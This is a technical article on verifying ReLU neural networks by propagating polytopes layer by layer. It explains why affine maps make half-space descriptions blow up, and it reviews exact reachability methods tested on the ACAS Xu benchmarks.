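# Verifying neural networks by propagating polytopes, and why affine maps scale poorly

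## What it means to push a set of inputs through a network

Verifying a trained neural network means proving that no input in a stated range produces a forbidden output. One family of methods treats the whole range of inputs as a single shape, computes how each layer transforms it, and checks whether the final shape contains any forbidden outputs. The first exact tools of this kind used polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat sides. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Much of the later work has sought better ways to store such shapes.

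### The network and the question

A feed-forward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, y = Wx + b, to its input vector x, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed after training. It then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(y, 0), to each coordinate of y, replacing negative values with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each coordinate of a layer is one neuron. Without any ReLUs, the whole chain would be a single affine map.

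The reachable set of an input set I is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in I. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as deciding whether the reachable set of I intersects an unsafe set U, where linear inequalities define both I and U. An input in I that produces an output in U is a counterexample. If there is none, the network is safe for this I and U.

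The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 GB that turned sensor readings into steering advice, and they trained neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turned 45 of these networks into a verification benchmark, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the lowest score determines the advice.

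For example, in property 3 of the benchmark, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both are moving fast. These conditions set upper and lower limits on the five inputs, so I is a five-dimensional box. The network must not answer "clear of conflict", so U is the set of outputs where the score for that answer is no larger than any of the other four. Four linear inequalities define this set.

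Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Properties 1 to 4, checked on all 45 networks, give the 180 instances that Bak and colleagues used. Properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each and bring the total to 186. Violating one of these properties does not always mean the system is faulty. Katz and colleagues found that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, but they describe this behaviour as acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

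### Why testing does not settle it

Running the network on many individual inputs instead can prove it unsafe, since one bad output is enough, but cannot prove it safe. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the input set I contains infinitely many points. Even a grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs, which has ten billion points, could still miss a fault between them. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous function.

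Even careful sampling can miss violations. In VNN-COMP, an annual contest, the organisers run competing verifiers on shared benchmarks. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample points evenly over the input set and then searches outward from the most promising ones. On ACAS Xu it found 42 of the 47 violations, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Several other tools found all 47. In SobolBox's own description, its "safe" answers are "high-confidence but unsound", which seems fair. The result is good for sampling, but ACAS Xu has only five inputs.

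Search can do much worse. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built 26 networks containing 206 hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to be wrong at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else, then discarded any planted point that a stronger attack could still find. Failing to find a counterexample in these networks is therefore no evidence that they are safe. The networks are artificial, and there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary network's faults to be so well hidden, but an outside observer can't tell whether they are.

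### One layer acting on a square

Take the square of inputs in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Like any polytope, it has two standard descriptions. The half-space description is a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ d, here x₁ ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1. The vertex description is a list of the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the polytope is the smallest convex set that contains them.

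Now send the square through a layer with two neurons, whose affine map is

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1
y₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − 1.

This map turns the square by 45 degrees, stretches its sides by a factor of about 1.41 and moves its centre to (1, −1). The result is a diamond with corners (3, −1), (1, −3), (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

Next, the method applies the ReLU one neuron at a time. Over the diamond, y₁ ranges from −1 to 3, so the first neuron is unstable, meaning its input can take either sign over the current set. The ReLU treats the two signs differently, so the method cuts the diamond in two along the line y₁ = 0, a step called splitting. The ReLU leaves the part to the right of the line unchanged. The part to the left is a small triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (0, −2), where the ReLU replaces y₁ with zero and so flattens the triangle onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 0).

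The second neuron's ReLU sends the whole flattened segment to the origin, because y₂ is never positive there, so no cut is needed. On the right-hand piece, y₂ ranges from −3 to 1, so the neuron is unstable and the method splits again, along y₂ = 0. The upper part, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), stays unchanged. The lower part collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0).

The layer's reachable set is therefore a triangle with a spike along the axis from (2, 0) to (3, 0). It is not convex, because (1, 1) and (3, 0) belong to it but their midpoint (2, 0.5) does not. No single polytope can represent it exactly, so an exact method must pass a list of pieces to the next layer, where each piece may split again. On each final piece, every ReLU is either always on or always off, so the network acts as a single affine map.

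The other option is to use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true reachable set, such as the box with y₁ between 0 and 3 and y₂ between 0 and 1. If the box does not intersect U, the layer is safe, because the true set lies inside the box. If it does, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the true set.

Suppose U is the region where y₁ ≥ 2 and y₂ ≥ 0.25. The true set avoids U, since only the spike extends beyond y₁ = 2, and it lies at height zero. The box overlaps U, and a tighter polytope would not help, because every convex set that contains the triangle and the spike also contains (2, 0.5), which lies in U. Proving this layer safe requires at least one split or a representation that can hold a non-convex set.

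### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is safe. Checking a single box is sound but incomplete, because the result is sometimes "unknown". Splitting at every unstable neuron and tracking each piece exactly is both sound and complete. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, and some give up completeness for speed.

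These are properties of an algorithm, and a program that implements it may not have them. Reluplex ran in floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues left guaranteeing soundness under rounding error to future work. Zhou and colleagues used their hidden counterexamples to look for implementation errors and found bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

### How hard the exact question is

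Katz and colleagues also argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Here, a "yes" answer means that some input in I reaches U, which is the bad outcome. Roughly, NP-complete means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

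Their argument for hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false terms with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. One ReLU is enough to compute a clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. Add up the outputs of n clauses and ask whether the sum can reach n, and the verification problem has become the 3-SAT problem. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

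Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of this proof. The original proof used a counterexample input as the certificate, but didn't show that such an input could always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-or-off pattern of the ReLUs. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and a linear program (the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) determines whether any input in I produces that pattern and an output in U. They also strengthened the result by showing that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty doesn't depend on depth. If the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

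Having few inputs, such as the five in ACAS Xu, makes the problem easier, but only to a limited extent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple brute-force enumeration is already close to optimal in how its running time grows with the input dimension.

Proving safety is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it too is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also lacks the short certificate that a single unsafe input provides, because a proof of safety has to account for every input. This difference appeared in VNN-COMP 2026, which included 100 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, half of them satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools found a satisfying input for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove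 any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Four other tools solved all 100.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be far easier to verify. With 300 ReLU neurons, an ACAS Xu network has at most 2³⁰⁰ on-or-off patterns, but the inputs covered by a real property produce only a tiny fraction of them. In 2017 Reluplex needed about four and a half days in total to prove property 1 on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Unless every NP-complete problem turns out to be easy, no method can be fast on all networks. Bak and colleagues, like most of the field, therefore judge their improvements by running times on a fixed benchmark.

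### What a set representation has to support

The hardness results concern the number of pieces. The cost of handling each piece is a separate matter, and it depends on how the program stores the set. The algorithm that Bak and colleagues describe carries one piece at a time through the network, and it needs five operations:

- applying an affine map, once per layer
- finding the range of a coordinate, once per neuron, to see whether the neuron is unstable
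- cutting the set by a half-space (the points that satisfy one linear inequality), which is how a split happens
- setting a coordinate to zero, wherever the ReLU is off
- testing whether a set is empty, which decides the verdict once the program has cut the final piece by the inequalities of U.

Three of these operations work well on a polytope in half-space description. A cut adds one inequality, finding the range of a coordinate takes two linear programs, and testing for emptiness takes one. But Bak and colleagues note that there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine map to a half-space description in high dimensions. Setting a coordinate to zero has the same problem because it is an affine map whose matrix is the identity with one diagonal entry changed to zero.

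## Why mapping a polytope is cheap in one description and costly in another

How hard it is to apply an affine map to a half-space description depends on whether the map loses dimensions. Suppose a polytope consists of the points x with Ax ≤ d, and a layer sends it through y = Wx + b. Applying the map means finding a list of inequalities in y whose solutions are exactly the points of the image. This is routine algebra when W preserves dimensions, but when it loses them, the new list can be thousands of times longer than the old one.

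### What the weight matrix does to the inequalities

If W is square and invertible, each y comes from exactly one x, namely W⁻¹(y − b). Substituting this into Ax ≤ d gives

AW⁻¹y ≤ d + AW⁻¹b,

a list of the same length as the original. The work amounts to a matrix inversion and a product. The map that turned the square into a diamond was of this kind. Its inverse is x₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/2 − 1 and x₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/2, so the side x₁ ≤ 1 of the square becomes the side y₁ − y₂ ≤ 4 of the diamond.

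Many layers have more neurons than inputs. If such a layer never sends two inputs to the same output, the image is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) replace the inverse with the pseudoinverse W†, which recovers x from any y the layer can produce. They also add equalities that fix the position of y in every direction perpendicular to the sheet, because the substituted inequalities alone would let y move off it without limit. The result is exact and not much longer. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network maps five inputs to 50 neuron values, so a box with ten inequalities becomes a set with ten inequalities and 45 equalities, as long as the columns of W are linearly independent.

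The difficulty starts when W sends different points of the polytope to the same output, which happens when W has fewer rows than columns, or is square but singular. A point y then belongs to the image if at least one of the many x that map to it satisfies Ax ≤ d. Entesari and Fazlyab write all of these as x = W†(y − b) + Fζ, where the columns of F span the directions that W collapses and ζ is a vector of free variables. Substituting gives

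AW†y + AFζ ≤ d + AW†b,

which describes a polytope in the joint space of y and ζ. The image is the projection of this polytope onto y, meaning the shadow it casts there. (If W is singular and square, the shadow is also flat and needs equalities as well.) To describe the shadow by inequalities in y alone, a program has to eliminate every component of ζ.

A network contains singular maps even if all its weight matrices are invertible. The matrix that sets an inactive neuron's coordinate yᵢ to zero is singular, since it merges all points that differ only in that coordinate. Applying it therefore means eliminating the variable yᵢ and then adding the equality yᵢ = 0.

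Flat sets are sometimes an exception. If one of the equalities already expresses yᵢ in terms of the other coordinates, substitution removes yᵢ and the list does not grow. This helps with ACAS Xu, where the sets lie in 50-dimensional layers but never have more than five dimensions themselves. The list can grow only if the map lowers the dimension of the set itself. In a network with many inputs, the sets can have many more dimensions, so the map can remove more of them.

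### Eliminating a variable from a cube

Take the cube of points with x₁, x₂ and x₃ between −1 and 1, and the layer

y₁ = x₁ + x₃
y₂ = x₂ + x₃.

Three dimensions become two, so one variable has to go, and x₃ is a convenient choice. Since x₁ = y₁ − x₃ and x₂ = y₂ − x₃, the six inequalities of the cube turn into six bounds on x₃. It must be at least y₁ − 1, y₂ − 1 and −1, and at most y₁ + 1, y₂ + 1 and 1. A suitable x₃ exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds any upper bound, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 conditions:

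| | x₃ ≤ y₁ + 1 | x₃ ≤ y₂ + 1 | x₃ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ ≥ y₁ − 1 | always true | y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2 | y₁ ≤ 2 |
| x₃ ≥ y₂ − 1 | y₂ − y₁ ≤ 2 | always true | y₂ ≤ 2 |
| x₃ ≥ −1 | y₁ ≥ −2 | y₂ ≥ −2 | always true |

Three of the nine inequalities hold for every y. The other six describe a hexagon with corners (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Four of its sides are the ranges of y₁ and y₂. The two slanted sides limit y₁ − y₂ more tightly than those ranges do. This difference equals x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed 2, so the point (2, −2) is unreachable.

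This procedure is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Joseph Fourier devised in the 1820s and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered in 1936. It also handles an inactive neuron. The small triangle from the earlier example, where the first neuron was off, satisfies y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ −2 − y₂ and y₁ ≤ 0. Combining each lower bound on y₁ with the upper bound eliminates y₁ and leaves −2 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0. Adding y₁ = 0 gives the segment onto which the ReLU flattened the triangle.

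### How fast the list grows

Suppose p inequalities bound the unwanted variable from below, q bound it from above and r do not involve it. Eliminating the variable leaves pq + r inequalities. If m inequalities split evenly between lower and upper bounds, that makes m²/4, as Tiwary (2008) notes in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*. Each further elimination can square the number again, so the bound after k steps is 4(m/4)^(2ᵏ). Starting from 12 inequalities, the bound is 36 after one step, 324 after two, 26,244 after three and over 172 million after four. Entesari and Fazlyab cite this kind of doubly exponential complexity as their reason for bounding the projection in directions chosen beforehand instead of computing it exactly.

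Most of these inequalities are redundant, meaning the others already imply them. A linear program can test each inequality by maximising its left-hand side subject to the rest. Deleting the redundant ones after each step leaves one inequality for each facet (a flat side of the highest dimension), and the growth is then singly exponential at worst. This can still make the computation impractical because, as Tiwary points out, the intermediate polytopes can have exponentially many facets even when the final projection has only a few.

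The number of facets can also grow. A larger version of the cube example has 50 inputs between −1 and 1 and 49 outputs yᵢ = xᵢ + x₅₀. Eliminating x₅₀ pairs each of its 50 lower bounds with each of its 50 upper bounds, giving 2,500 inequalities. Of these, 50 are always true and the other 2,450 all define facets, so the map turns a 50-dimensional cube with 100 facets into a 49-dimensional set with 2,450.

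The image of an n-dimensional cube in d dimensions has at most 2·C(n, d−1) facets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each column of W is the direction of one family of parallel cube edges after the map. In d dimensions, d − 1 independent columns fix the slope of a facet, and each such choice gives one pair of opposite facets. In the hexagon example, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hexagon has one pair of opposite sides parallel to each, for a total of 2·C(3, 1) = 6 sides.

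With n = 50, the original box has 100 facets. The formula gives its image 460,600 facets in five dimensions and about five billion in ten. The count peaks at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁴ in 26 dimensions.

An image reaches these maxima whenever every d columns of W are linearly independent, and a matrix with randomly chosen entries has this property with probability 1. Trained weights aren't random, and a layer with many exact zeros can fall well short of the maxima. But a dense layer applied to a box, the usual input set, should come close.

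### Why a vertex list is no escape

In the vertex description, the shape of W makes no difference. An algorithm multiplies each vertex by W, adds b, and discards any point that is no longer a corner, which it can test with one linear program per point. The eight corners of the cube map to seven points, because (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) both map to (0, 0). That point lies inside the hexagon, and the other six are its corners.

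So it is tempting to convert to vertices for the map and convert back afterwards. The trouble is that the two descriptions are good at different things, as Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, explain in their introduction. For the five operations of a verifier, the comparison looks like this:

| Operation | Half-space description | Vertex description |
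|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Substitution, or elimination if the map collapses the set | Map each vertex |
| Range of a coordinate | Two linear programs | Read off the smallest and largest values |
| Cut by a half-space | Add one inequality | Find every edge that crosses the cut |
| Set a coordinate to zero | Usually elimination | Overwrite the coordinate |
| Test for emptiness | One linear program | See whether the list is empty |

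Vertices are easier to map than facets, but they make cuts harder, and the list of vertices can be very long. A cube in n dimensions has 2n facets but 2ⁿ vertices, so a box with five inputs has 10 facets and 32 vertices, while one with 50 inputs has 100 facets and about 10¹⁵ vertices. Using vertices to map the 50-dimensional box to five dimensions would mean mapping all 10¹⁵ of them to find the 463,052 that remain vertices of the image. The list is manageable for a handful of inputs, and some later verifiers keep vertices throughout.

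Cutting is the other weakness of a vertex list. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a method for exploring possible designs of energy systems, uses the standard update. It discards the vertices outside the half-space and creates a new one wherever the cutting plane crosses an edge between an inside vertex and an outside one. But a list of vertices doesn't show which pairs are joined by an edge. For example, the right half of the hexagon has corners (0, 2), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). Cutting it along y₂ = 0 and keeping the upper part creates a new corner at (0, 0), on the edge from (0, 2) to (0, −2). The line from (2, 2) to (0, −2) also crosses the cut, at (1, 0), but it runs through the interior, so (1, 0) is not a corner. A program without edge information has to pair every inside vertex with every outside one and then discard the points that aren't corners. This is the same pairing step as in Fourier–Motzkin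 elimination, applied to points instead of inequalities.

Each layer of a ReLU network begins with an affine map, which is easier to compute when the polytope is described by its vertices. Unstable neurons then require cuts, which are easier with half-spaces, and inactive neurons require further maps. A program that switches to the easier description each time must convert every piece at every layer.

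### How programs convert between the descriptions

One of the two dominant methods is the double description method, which Motzkin and colleagues published in 1953. It takes the inequalities one at a time and updates the vertex list after each, essentially by the cutting step above. Its weakness is similar to that of Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the intermediate vertex lists can be exponentially longer than the final one, so the order of the inequalities can matter a great deal.

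Reverse search, introduced by David Avis and Komei Fukuda (1992), builds on the simplex method for linear programs. The simplex method moves along the edges of a polytope from vertex to vertex until it reaches one that maximises a given linear function. If a fixed rule determines each step, the paths from all starting vertices form a tree rooted at that best vertex. Reverse search starts at the root and follows the steps backwards to reach every vertex. It doesn't need to store the vertices it has visited, and it is easy to run in parallel.

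The simplex method moves from basis to basis, where a basis is a set of d inequalities that determine a vertex in d dimensions. In a simple polytope, exactly d facets meet at each vertex, so each vertex has one basis. For simple polytopes, *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) gives the running time of reverse search as proportional to the number of vertices times the number of facets times the dimension. A vertex where more than d facets meet has several bases, and reverse search may visit it once for each.

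Unfortunately, images of boxes are usually not simple. In the five-dimensional example, each of the 460,600 facets is a slanted four-dimensional box with 16 corners. The polytope has 463,052 vertices, so an average vertex lies on almost 16 facets, while each vertex of a simple five-dimensional polytope lies on five.

The maximum size of a conversion's output also depends on dimension. By the upper bound theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970, a five-dimensional polytope with 100 facets has at most 9,312 vertices. In ten dimensions, the limit for the same number of facets is about 61 million. But for randomly generated polytopes, *Polyhedral Control Design* cites an expected running time for the double description method that grows only as the square of the number of facets. Random polytopes seem a poor guide to the sets inside a network, though, because those sets have been repeatedly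 projected and cut along coordinate planes.

Errors in conversion can also make a verifier unsound. If a program misses a vertex, the stored set is too small, and the verifier could call an unsafe network safe. Allamigeon and colleagues developed a check for this, based on the fact that any linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex. For each listed vertex, they consider the directions in which that vertex is the farthest point. The list is complete exactly when these sets of directions together cover the whole space. They verified their checker in the proof assistant Rocq, except for some covering and graph theorems that they proved on paper. It typically ran 1.5 to 5 times faster than the enumeration it was checking. Checking a conversion is therefore practical wherever the conversion itself is, but it does not shorten the list of vertices.

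### What is provably hard

No algorithm can write out five billion inequalities quickly, so measuring running time against the input length alone isn't very informative. Researchers instead ask whether an algorithm runs in total polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. Such an algorithm may take a long time when the output is long, but it must be fast when the input and output are both short.

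Projection is hard for a verifier that stores polytopes as half-spaces. Tiwary proved that computing the facets of a projection from the facets of the original polytope is NP-hard, even when the running time may grow with the length of the output. His proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a polytope P₁, given by half-spaces, has a point outside a polytope P₂, given by vertices. A point x lies in both if it satisfies the inequalities of P₁ and is a weighted average of the vertices of P₂. With the weights as extra variables, these conditions form a half-space description, and eliminating the weights leaves the intersection of P₁ and P₂. If P₁ lies inside P₂, this intersection is P₁, so a fast elimination algorithm would soon return the inequalities of P₁. If the algorithm returned anything else, or ran past its time limit for an output of that length, P₁ would have to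 have a point outside P₂.

The difficulty of the other versions depends on the descriptions involved. Tiwary's results for arbitrary directions of projection include the following:

- from vertices to vertices, the problem is polynomial
- from half-spaces to vertices, it is NP-hard
- from vertices to half-spaces, it is exactly as hard as vertex enumeration, the conversion of half-spaces to vertices
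- from half-spaces to both descriptions at once, it is again as hard as vertex enumeration.

Producing both lists could be easier than producing one of them, because the longer output allows a longer running time.

Tiwary also found an easier case. If no direction of projection is parallel to a face of the polytope, an algorithm can list the facets of the projection in total polynomial time, and randomly chosen directions satisfy this condition with probability 1. The projections caused by inactive neurons generally do not satisfy it, because they are along coordinate axes, and when an earlier split has left a facet on yⱼ = 0 for some other neuron, that facet is parallel to those axes. Even when the condition holds, the algorithm is slow if the projection has billions of facets.

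The complexity of vertex enumeration is less clear. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, a 2002 catalogue by Volker Kaibel and Marc Pfetsch, lists it as polynomial in any fixed dimension and solvable in total polynomial time for simple polytopes, but open in general. In 2008 Leonid Khachiyan and colleagues proved a hardness result. *Enumerating Vertices of 0/1-Polyhedra associated with 0/1-Totally Unimodular Matrices* (Elbassioni, 2017) explains that this result concerns unbounded polyhedra with exponentially many directions in which they extend to infinity. It does not cover the sets in a verifier, because they are bounded.

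For bounded polytopes there are only partial answers. Elbassioni notes that for 0/1 polytopes, whose vertices have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, an algorithm can list the vertices with at most a polynomial delay between one and the next. *Polynomial time vertex enumeration of convex polytopes of bounded branch-width* (2014) gives a total polynomial time algorithm for polytopes whose constraint matrix has low branch-width, a measure of how tightly its parts are connected. *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can estimate the number of vertices of 0/1 polytopes in general.

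The general bounded case still appears to be open. In October 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues wrote that nobody knows whether every complete vertex list has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A total polynomial time algorithm for vertex enumeration would provide one, so none was known then. Recent AI work in mathematics does not seem to have settled the question. None of the theoretical computer science and combinatorics titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), as of 7 October, is about vertex enumeration. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes two related results that OpenAI released on 24 November, neither of which shortens a long list of facets. The first shows that the shortest path along the edges between two vertices of a polytope can be longer than any polynomial in its dimension and number of facets,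 so the simplex method can need that many steps. The second is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and inequalities and not on the size of the numbers in them.

### The image without its half-space list

All of this computation comes from writing out the image as an explicit list of half-spaces. A program can test whether a point y belongs to the image by keeping x as a variable and checking whether some x satisfies both Ax ≤ d and Wx + b = y. This test is one linear program, and Tiwary uses it inside his hardness proof. Finding the range of an output coordinate takes two linear programs over x, with no elimination.

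The reduction in storage is just as large. When the 50-dimensional box is mapped to five dimensions, the half-space list needs five coefficients and a bound for each of its 460,600 inequalities, or about 2.8 million numbers. The 250 weights, five biases and 100 box limits determine the same set with 355 numbers. Zonotopes, the first widely used alternative to explicit polytopes, store a set in essentially this way, as a centre and a list of generators.

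## Exact verification with unions of polytopes, 2017 to 2019

The first exact verifiers to compute reachable sets wrote out every image as an explicit polytope. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, December 2017) gave the basic method, which carries a list of polytopes through the network and returns the exact reachable set as their union. The method worked on small networks but ran out of time on most of ACAS Xu. Results published up to 2020 suggest that the main cause was the time spent on each polytope rather than the number of polytopes.

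### Sorting inputs by sign pattern

A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, one for each way of choosing which neurons are active (positive input) and which are inactive. For pattern h, let P_h be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying by P_h keeps the active coordinates and sets the others to zero. On inputs with this pattern, the layer therefore computes

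y = P_h(Wx + θ),

where θ is the bias vector (the b of earlier examples).

In outline, the method maps each incoming polytope by Wx + θ, cuts the image by sign pattern, sets the inactive coordinates to zero and collects the pieces for the next layer. The published algorithm makes the cuts before the map. It can do so because neuron i is active when wᵢx + θᵢ ≥ 0, where wᵢ is row i of W, and this is a linear inequality in the layer's input x. For each polytope Ax ≤ d and each pattern h, the algorithm

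- adds one inequality per neuron to Ax ≤ d, so that only the inputs with pattern h remain
- drops the pattern if no inputs remain
- applies y = P_h(Wx + θ) to the rest and stores the image as a new polytope.

The two-neuron layer that turned a square into a diamond has four patterns. With both neurons active, the image is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). With only the first active, it is the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0). The other two patterns each give the point (0, 0). The union is the triangle with its spike, as before.

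The preprint introduces P_h in its derivation but omits it from the final formulas. As printed, the formulas would leave inactive neurons at negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. The omission looks like a writing error, since a drawing in the preprint correctly shows the pieces flattened onto the axes. Liu and colleagues include P_h in their account of the method.

After the last layer, a linear program checks whether any of the final polytopes intersects the unsafe set U. The procedure is exact, so it is sound and complete. It returns only "safe" or "unsafe", without a counterexample, because a polytope of outputs does not record which inputs produced them.

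### An experiment with 49 neurons

Xiang and colleagues tried the method on one network with random weights, three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. Each input ranged from −1 to 1. They used Multi-Parametric Toolbox 3, a MATLAB library of polytope operations, on a personal computer with a 1.6 GHz processor. The computation took 1,238 seconds and produced a reachable set of 1,250 polytopes. Using four cores in parallel reduced the time to 705 seconds.

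They ran the network on 8,000 inputs from a regular grid, and every output fell inside the computed reachable set. This check would probably have exposed a large missing piece, but it could not rule out that the set was too large. They then tested two square unsafe regions, each two units wide. The reachable set touched the one centred on (0, 5) but not the one centred on (0, 0).

The 49 neurons have 2⁴⁹ conceivable patterns, or about 560 trillion, which is the preprint's bound on the number of polytopes. The actual number was smaller by a factor of more than 400 billion.

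### Why few inputs mean few pieces

Part of the explanation is geometric. Each neuron in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane in the input space, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space itself. With three inputs, the hyperplanes are ordinary planes, and seven of them cannot divide space into 128 regions. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use a standard bound: N hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

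C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions. For seven planes in three dimensions this is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64, so at least half of the 128 patterns match no region of inputs.

The bound follows from adding the planes one at a time. Six planes make at most 42 regions. They cross the seventh plane in at most six lines, which divide it into at most 22 parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so seven planes make at most 42 + 22 = 64 regions.

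In the experiment, the first layer produced only 20 pieces. The bound of 64 counts regions anywhere in space, and some of these would lie entirely outside the input cube.

The saving is much larger for wide layers with few inputs. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so the bound is about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) patterns. With 50 or more inputs there is no saving, because the sum then equals 2⁵⁰.

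Deeper layers are harder to bound. Within each piece, the network so far is a single affine map, so each neuron in the next layer again switches along a flat surface. The next layer can therefore cut each piece into at most 64 parts, and seven layers can produce at most 64⁷ = 2⁴² pieces, or about 4.4 trillion. But the observed count only grew from 20 to 1,250 over six further layers, roughly doubling with each layer, presumably because most switching surfaces miss most of the pieces, which are already small.

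Such slow growth is not guaranteed. Ferlez and Shoukry cite earlier constructions of deep networks whose number of affine regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a doubling per layer is exponential in depth. But for networks with a single hidden layer, they prove that verification takes time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. Their algorithm lists the regions by reverse search, Avis and Fukuda's method that also lists vertices, and solves one linear program per region for each output inequality.

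Listing the regions directly also avoids a weakness in the 2017 algorithm, which loops over all 2ⁿ patterns for every incoming polytope and rules out the empty ones individually. This is feasible with 128 patterns per polytope, but the same loop would have about 10¹⁵ steps on the first layer of an ACAS Xu network.

### Splitting one neuron at a time

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau et al., 2019) replaced this loop with the neuron-by-neuron procedure from the opening example, which splits a polytope only at its unstable neurons. The three people who wrote the 2017 preprint also worked on this paper. The order of the neurons affects the intermediate pieces but not the layer's reachable set.

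After each split, the program also checks whether the flattened piece lies inside the other one, and drops it if so. In the diamond example, the first split flattens the small triangle onto a segment that is already the left edge of the remaining piece. The program would drop the segment and finish with two pieces, the triangle and the spike.

The polytopes never interact, so different cores can process them at the same time. Tran and colleagues ran this parallel version on six ACAS Xu instances with four cores. Property 4 resembles property 3, except that the intruder is flying away from the aircraft at a lower speed than the aircraft's. Each network's label gives the index of the previous advisory, followed by the index of the time until loss of vertical separation. The last column gives the running time divided by the number of polytopes in the final set.

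| Property | Network | Final polytopes | Time (s) | Seconds per polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-4 | 345 | 4,638 | 13 |
| 3 | 2-9 | 188 | 2,138 | 11 |
| 3 | 5-9 | 107 | 1,037 | 10 |
| 4 | 2-9 | 16 | 249 | 16 |
| 4 | 3-8 | 295 | 3,283 | 11 |
| 4 | 5-7 | 34 | 523 | 15 |

All six instances are safe. The final check against U took less than three seconds in each case, so nearly all the time went into computing the reachable set. The program can then test other unsafe sets for the same inputs in little extra time, whereas Reluplex would have to start again for each one.

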